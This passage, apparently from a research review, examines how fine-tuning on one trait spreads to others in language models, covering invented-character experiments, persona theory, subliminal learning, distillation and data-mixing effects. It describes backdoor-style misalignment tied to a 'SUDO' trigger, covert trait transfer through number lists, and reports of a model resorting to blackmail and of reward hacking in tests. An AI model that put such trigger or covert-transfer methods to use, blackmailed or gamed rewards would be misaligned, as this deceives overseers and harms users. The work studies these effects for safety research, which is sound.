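| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
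| The reverse effect, of training B on A | 0.18 |

Prompting doesn't change weights, so its success suggests that some links between traits exist before fine-tuning. But the average effect of training on other traits predicted the results equally well, without using information about which trait the model was learning. Much of the matrix therefore reflects which traits are easy to shift. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on almost any trait tended to move the model back toward its base version.

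The last row is a problem for any prediction based only on the angle between two directions, because A's effect on B was only weakly related to B's effect on A after fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so the angle might predict interference better there.

Hunter and colleagues come nearest to measuring both how close named values are to each other and how much they interfere. They also analyzed activation directions for 24 traits, but in an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and their main comparison of predictors leaves out activation similarity. Nghiem and colleagues measured directions for honesty and six other traits before harmful training, but then tracked movement along those directions instead of testing how each trait changed in the model's behavior. There appears to be no published test of whether distances in a model's activations between values such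 as honesty, fairness and loyalty predict that model's full interference matrix.

Such a test would start with several models that differ in how closely they represent these values. Researchers would measure the directions and the strength of each signal at several layers, then publish a prediction for every cell of the matrix before any training. They would fine-tune each model on one value at a time, with several random seeds and a benign control for each dataset, and score its free-form answers on all the other values. Subtracting each column's average would remove the effect of traits that shift under almost any training. If closeness explains the spread, it should predict the remaining differences.

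A correlation could still have another cause, so the researchers would also need to change how closely the model represents two values. They could train copies of one model to represent the values further apart, check that its behavior is otherwise the same, and repeat the fine-tuning. If Cho and colleagues' explanation is right, the effects of harmful training would then spread less from one value to the other.

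## Could behaviors be linked by training data rather than by a common store?

Two behaviors may change together because they appeared together in a model's training text. A model trained on many stories about villains who lie and steal might become more likely to steal after learning to lie, even if no single evaluation underlies both behaviors. This is the persona route to joint change, in which behaviors are linked because they belong to the same character. Recent experiments show that researchers can deliberately create such a link between behaviors that have little to do with each other.

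### Three invented characters

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses three invented characters with two behaviors each. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is an alien that studies quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

For each character, another model wrote 1,000 documents describing both behaviors, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the next token, as in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the character's first behavior. For Ducky, these were answers to science questions in the style of a rubber duck.

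To test for the second behavior, the researchers asked each model ten questions and sampled ten answers to each. The behavior never appeared in models that had been trained only on the documents or had only been fine-tuned. After both steps, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Two other judges gave almost the same range. Training on the documents had barely changed Qwen's scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

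Training on similar behaviors that the documents did not describe had little effect. Learning to prefer eagles instead of owls brought out the love of acacia trees in 9% of Qwen's answers, and an interest in chemistry brought out the plan to conquer humanity in 10%. The other four substitutes, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse, gave 0–4%. Training on the behaviors that the documents did describe gave 49–93% in the same model.

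Some of this selectivity may come from the documents. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. But the links for Ducky and Quanquer were selective too, and their instructions contained no such rule. Quanquer's two behaviors were somewhat related, though, because the documents presented quantum computing as the way to conquer humanity.

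Hahm and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, training Qwen on the second behavior to see whether the first appeared. It did in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. The answers that discouraged friendships were in ordinary prose, so training on them may have suppressed the rubber-duck style. The way training answers are written, as well as the optimizer, can therefore make an interference matrix asymmetric.

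### Chains, prompts and steering

These links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that connected each character's second behavior with a third. In Ducky's case, the new documents described an assistant that wants the user to itself and so recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, to cause conflict. They did not mention Ducky, and no document described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky. Yet after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers. The corresponding figures were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl.

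A researcher might look for the origin of a link by searching the training data for documents that mention both behaviors. Here the search would find nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the link did not come from the data.

Prompting and steering can also bring out the second behavior, as fine-tuning does. When a system prompt told Qwen to show the first behavior, the second appeared in 45–56% of answers, compared with none in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Steering along the direction for the first behavior brought out the second in 60–90% of answers at the best settings. Those settings were picked from many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten answers each, so the figures exaggerate the typical effect. But the same steering had no effect at any setting in the model that had not been trained on the documents.

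The two behaviors' directions might have overlapped. To test this, Hahm and colleagues removed the part of the first direction that pointed along the second, then steered with the rest. The second behavior still appeared in up to 60–80% of answers. Later layers may connect the two signals, as they seem to do for the rank-1 adapter that causes emergent misalignment.

Unlearning the second behavior before fine-tuning kept it from appearing afterward, and the first behavior still reached 98–100%. Negative preference optimization may have suppressed only the answers that expressed the second behavior, leaving the association intact. Hahm and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring those answers back.

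### A character or a value?

Ducky's link between rubber-duck speech and hostility to friendship comes from about half a million words of invented text, but it would pass several of the controls for an interference study. It appears in two model families, training on similar behaviors does not produce it, and general damage can't explain it. A researcher who didn't know about the invented text could wrongly conclude that the two behaviors express a common value.

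Training data could also link behaviors that seem more naturally related. If training on flattery makes a model hide its mistakes, both behaviors might depend on a low regard for truth. Or the model might have learned to associate them from stories and articles that portray flatterers as people who hide their mistakes, without the behaviors depending on a shared value. The behaviors could change together in either case, so seeing them do so doesn't show which explanation is right.

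However, a learned association must be implemented somewhere in the weights, because the model no longer has the training documents when it answers. The interference is therefore still evidence about the model's internal organization, though it may reflect how the model represents a character. A character includes a way of speaking, tastes and factual beliefs, most of which are not values.

Measuring traits with no moral content is one way to tell whether flattery and hiding mistakes share an evaluation of truth or belong to a character. If they share an evaluation of truth, training on flattery should mainly affect behaviors where truth is at stake. If they belong to a character, the model's style and tastes may change too, as happened when models trained on archaic bird names started to answer like people from the nineteenth century.

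A more direct test would be to change the association. Researchers could train a model on documents about flatterers who openly admit their mistakes, then fine-tune it to flatter. If the model no longer hid its mistakes, the original interference probably came from an association in the text. If it still hid them, shared computation would be more likely. The documents would have to leave the model's existing honesty unchanged, because a model that had become more honest overall would also stop hiding its mistakes.

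### Characters from pre-training

Hahm and colleagues' documents made up half of the text in their first training stage, a far larger share than any one character has in ordinary pre-training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in realistic pre-training data. Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about which character, of those learned in pre-training, the Assistant is. This implies that such links do form.

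In the language of probability, if c is a character, x a prompt and y the answer in the training data, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 10% probability that it is a saboteur. If the careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time, one example of insecure code raises the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. If the user asked for insecure code and both characters would have provided it, the probability stays at 10%.

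The same reasoning gives the effect on another behavior, B:

change in B = Σ_c [P(c | training) − P(c)] · P(B | c)

If the saboteur recommends a crime in 40% of answers and the careful programmer never does, the overall rate rises from 4% to about 34%. With only two characters, each cell of the interference matrix equals the size of the shift between them multiplied by the difference in how often they show the behavior. The matrix therefore has rank 1, as it would under general damage. A double dissociation would require at least three characters. Real fine-tuning uses gradient descent and may not follow these formulas closely.

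Marks and colleagues support their account with several kinds of evidence, including an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, even though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Ducky's case goes further because fine-tuning brought out the second behavior without anyone naming the character.

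Evidence also comes from inside the models. When researchers strengthen features for sycophancy and secrecy that are active on text about people, the Assistant shows those behaviors too. An axis that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters exists before post-training, as does the persona subspace that Nadaf found. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training moves a model toward one region of this space but only loosely ties it there. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at finding representations from pre-training than those created by post-training, which would bias the evidence in favor of their own account.

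Traits may not be linked in characters the way they are in real people, because pre-training text also includes villains, caricatures and fictional robots. Hunter and colleagues' weak predictions from human traits are therefore not strong evidence against the persona account.

### Training on a character directly

If harmful fine-tuning works by changing a character, data that displays the character openly should be especially effective. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance while playing an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. They fine-tuned on these answers and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on incorrect advice.

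The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice across varied test questions, and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. The incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "character", a disposition that controls behavior across many tasks. They do not claim it is the only cause of emergent misalignment.

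The comparison is good evidence that a disposition can change without a loss of capability, but weaker evidence about why the effects of narrow training spread. An openly evil answer about car maintenance already shows the trait that the researchers later measure, so the model has less to generalize. The researchers also used a strict measure of misalignment, which counted only intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice alone did not count. With a broader measure, Nadaf found that training on bad advice did misalign the same Qwen model.

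Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 benign answers to the same prompts without it. The models showed the evil trait strongly with the trigger and stayed near their original level without it. Su and colleagues had thus deliberately produced the conditional misalignment that standard questions can miss.

### Tracing characters to web text

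Vetter and colleagues tried to find out where a model's bad characters come from. The pre-training data of their four models is not public, so they used a million web documents from an open collection. For each of 23 features that produce misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the feature and examined the top 1,000.

Some features mostly responded to villains, domination and abuse. Others, such as features for sarcasm, responded to a tone found across many subjects. In some cases, no single topic accounted for more than 10% of the top documents, so a search for harmful subject matter could miss much of the text related to these features.

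This evidence is correlational. A document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it, and the models may never have trained on these particular documents. Marks and colleagues cite a more direct experiment by Tice and others (2026). Adding descriptions of malign AI systems to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of benign ones made it behave better.

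Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But few answers were misaligned when they trained a model on documents turned into answers to suitable questions, with the human-written content and tone preserved. At most 4.6% of that model's answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent in the same run. After training on new questions and answers that another model wrote based on the documents, up to 10.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned and only 5% were incoherent.

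The new question-and-answer pairs also worked on a model other than the one whose features were used to select the documents. Similar pairs based on random documents produced less misalignment (4.0% in Gemma 3, compared with 10.4% for the new pairs), so the content mattered as well as the format. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the Assistant role. That would also fit Ducky's case, where the documents had no visible effect until the model learned to answer questions in Ducky's style. But the experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

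### Links that meaning does not explain

Some behaviors change together even though no reader could see a connection between the training data and the result. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls extended lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists also named the owl as its favorite animal. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in the same way, even when the training data never mentions violence.

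Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that this transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. If the numbers carried a meaning associated with owls, they should also affect models that started from different weights.

A first-order calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs by about ∇f(x) · Δ. Training the student to match it moves the student's weights by

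η(∇f(x) · Δ)∇f(x)

The dot product of this step with Δ is η(∇f(x) · Δ)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student in the direction of the teacher's whole change, which includes the preference for owls. If the student had started from different weights, its gradient for the same input would differ, and the result would not hold.

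The calculation assumes ordinary gradient descent, and it can't be the whole explanation. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, the trait transferred when they trained adapters with a version of Adam but not with ordinary gradient descent.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced a similar effect without a teacher. They trained models to predict random numbers from 0 to 999 and calculated how much each number in the data would push a model toward naming a particular animal, such as the elephant. They then retrained the original model while ignoring selected numbers, and its reported favorite animal changed. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds.

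That variation makes it unlikely that the model learned the association from text, because books and websites do not change with the random seed. The numbers and the animal seem to be connected through accidental overlaps in the weights, which suggests that an interference matrix can contain links that reflect neither a common value nor a common character. But Long and Paulo chose the numbers for their effect on the answer, so this preliminary result doesn't show that large accidental links are common. Repeating training with different seeds should help expose such links.

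### Traits inherited from a teacher

Developers often train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* cites evidence that distillation can pass on negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship, even after researchers remove the examples that obviously show these traits.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem in Google's Gemini. A version that had been through only supervised fine-tuning sometimes became confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced both traits largely to the teacher model that had written the training answers. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different teacher's answers removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out did not. Apparently, the remaining examples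 were enough to pass on the traits, but the new teacher's answers counteracted their effect.

Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For example, the filters may miss mild examples of a trait, the transfer may be subliminal, or the student may infer the teacher's character from answers that look harmless. Only subliminal transfer would be a clear exception to the view that models learn associations from meaning. They still do not know which properties of the filtered data carry the traits.

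In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that removing examples from an OLMo model's training data also barely changed most of the behaviors they targeted, including ordinary habits such as using bold text, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Olmo-3's values changed during post-training, possibly in unintended ways, and that it remains unclear how the data caused this.

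A student model can inherit traits from the teacher model that writes its training data. This is a problem for interference studies because models write many of the datasets that researchers use to train dispositions. If one teacher writes both the flattering answers and the benign control answers, comparing the two runs should cancel out most of what the student inherits from the teacher in general. But a teacher told to flatter may change in other ways too, and those changes could reach the student. Researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment with answers from an unrelated model or from people.

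### When clean data changes the lesson

What a model learns from an example also depends on the other examples in the training set. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it extend 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

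Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no effect, and using twenty times as many of Michael's lists gave at most 4% German answers.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. After training on 600 examples in which a user named Michael received archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B sounded like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. A similar experiment trained a model on examples of reward hacking with a system prompt that asked for it. With that prompt, the model was misaligned in 6.7% of answers, compared with 4.3% before training. When honest answers under a normal prompt made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under the reward-hacking prompt but hardly changed under the normal one.

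Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model learn what the unusual answers depend on. In the German experiment, Michael's name and the number task always appear together, so either could explain the teacher's behavior. Training favors the task because it is the more prominent feature, and a small weight change is enough to link it to German. Ordinary conversation does not involve lists of numbers, so the link has no effect there. In the clean examples, the task appears without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

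Their simple regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears when a conversation mentions Michael. n_p is the number of examples from the German teacher, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 of Michael's lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

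The experiments mostly follow this pattern. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the names from every prompt. However, the regression does not explain why Gemma-3-4b could learn the trait from about 50,000 of Michael's lists without any clean data. The experiments also used only two small models and an image classifier.

Each row of an interference matrix therefore reflects a whole training set, not just the examples that show the target behavior. Researchers who add benign data to a harmful dataset, perhaps to preserve a model's general abilities, could create a link that appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the harmful examples. Training a separate copy of the model on the benign data avoids this problem. Testing each model with and without the names, system prompts and formats that distinguish the harmful examples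 from the benign ones would also help.
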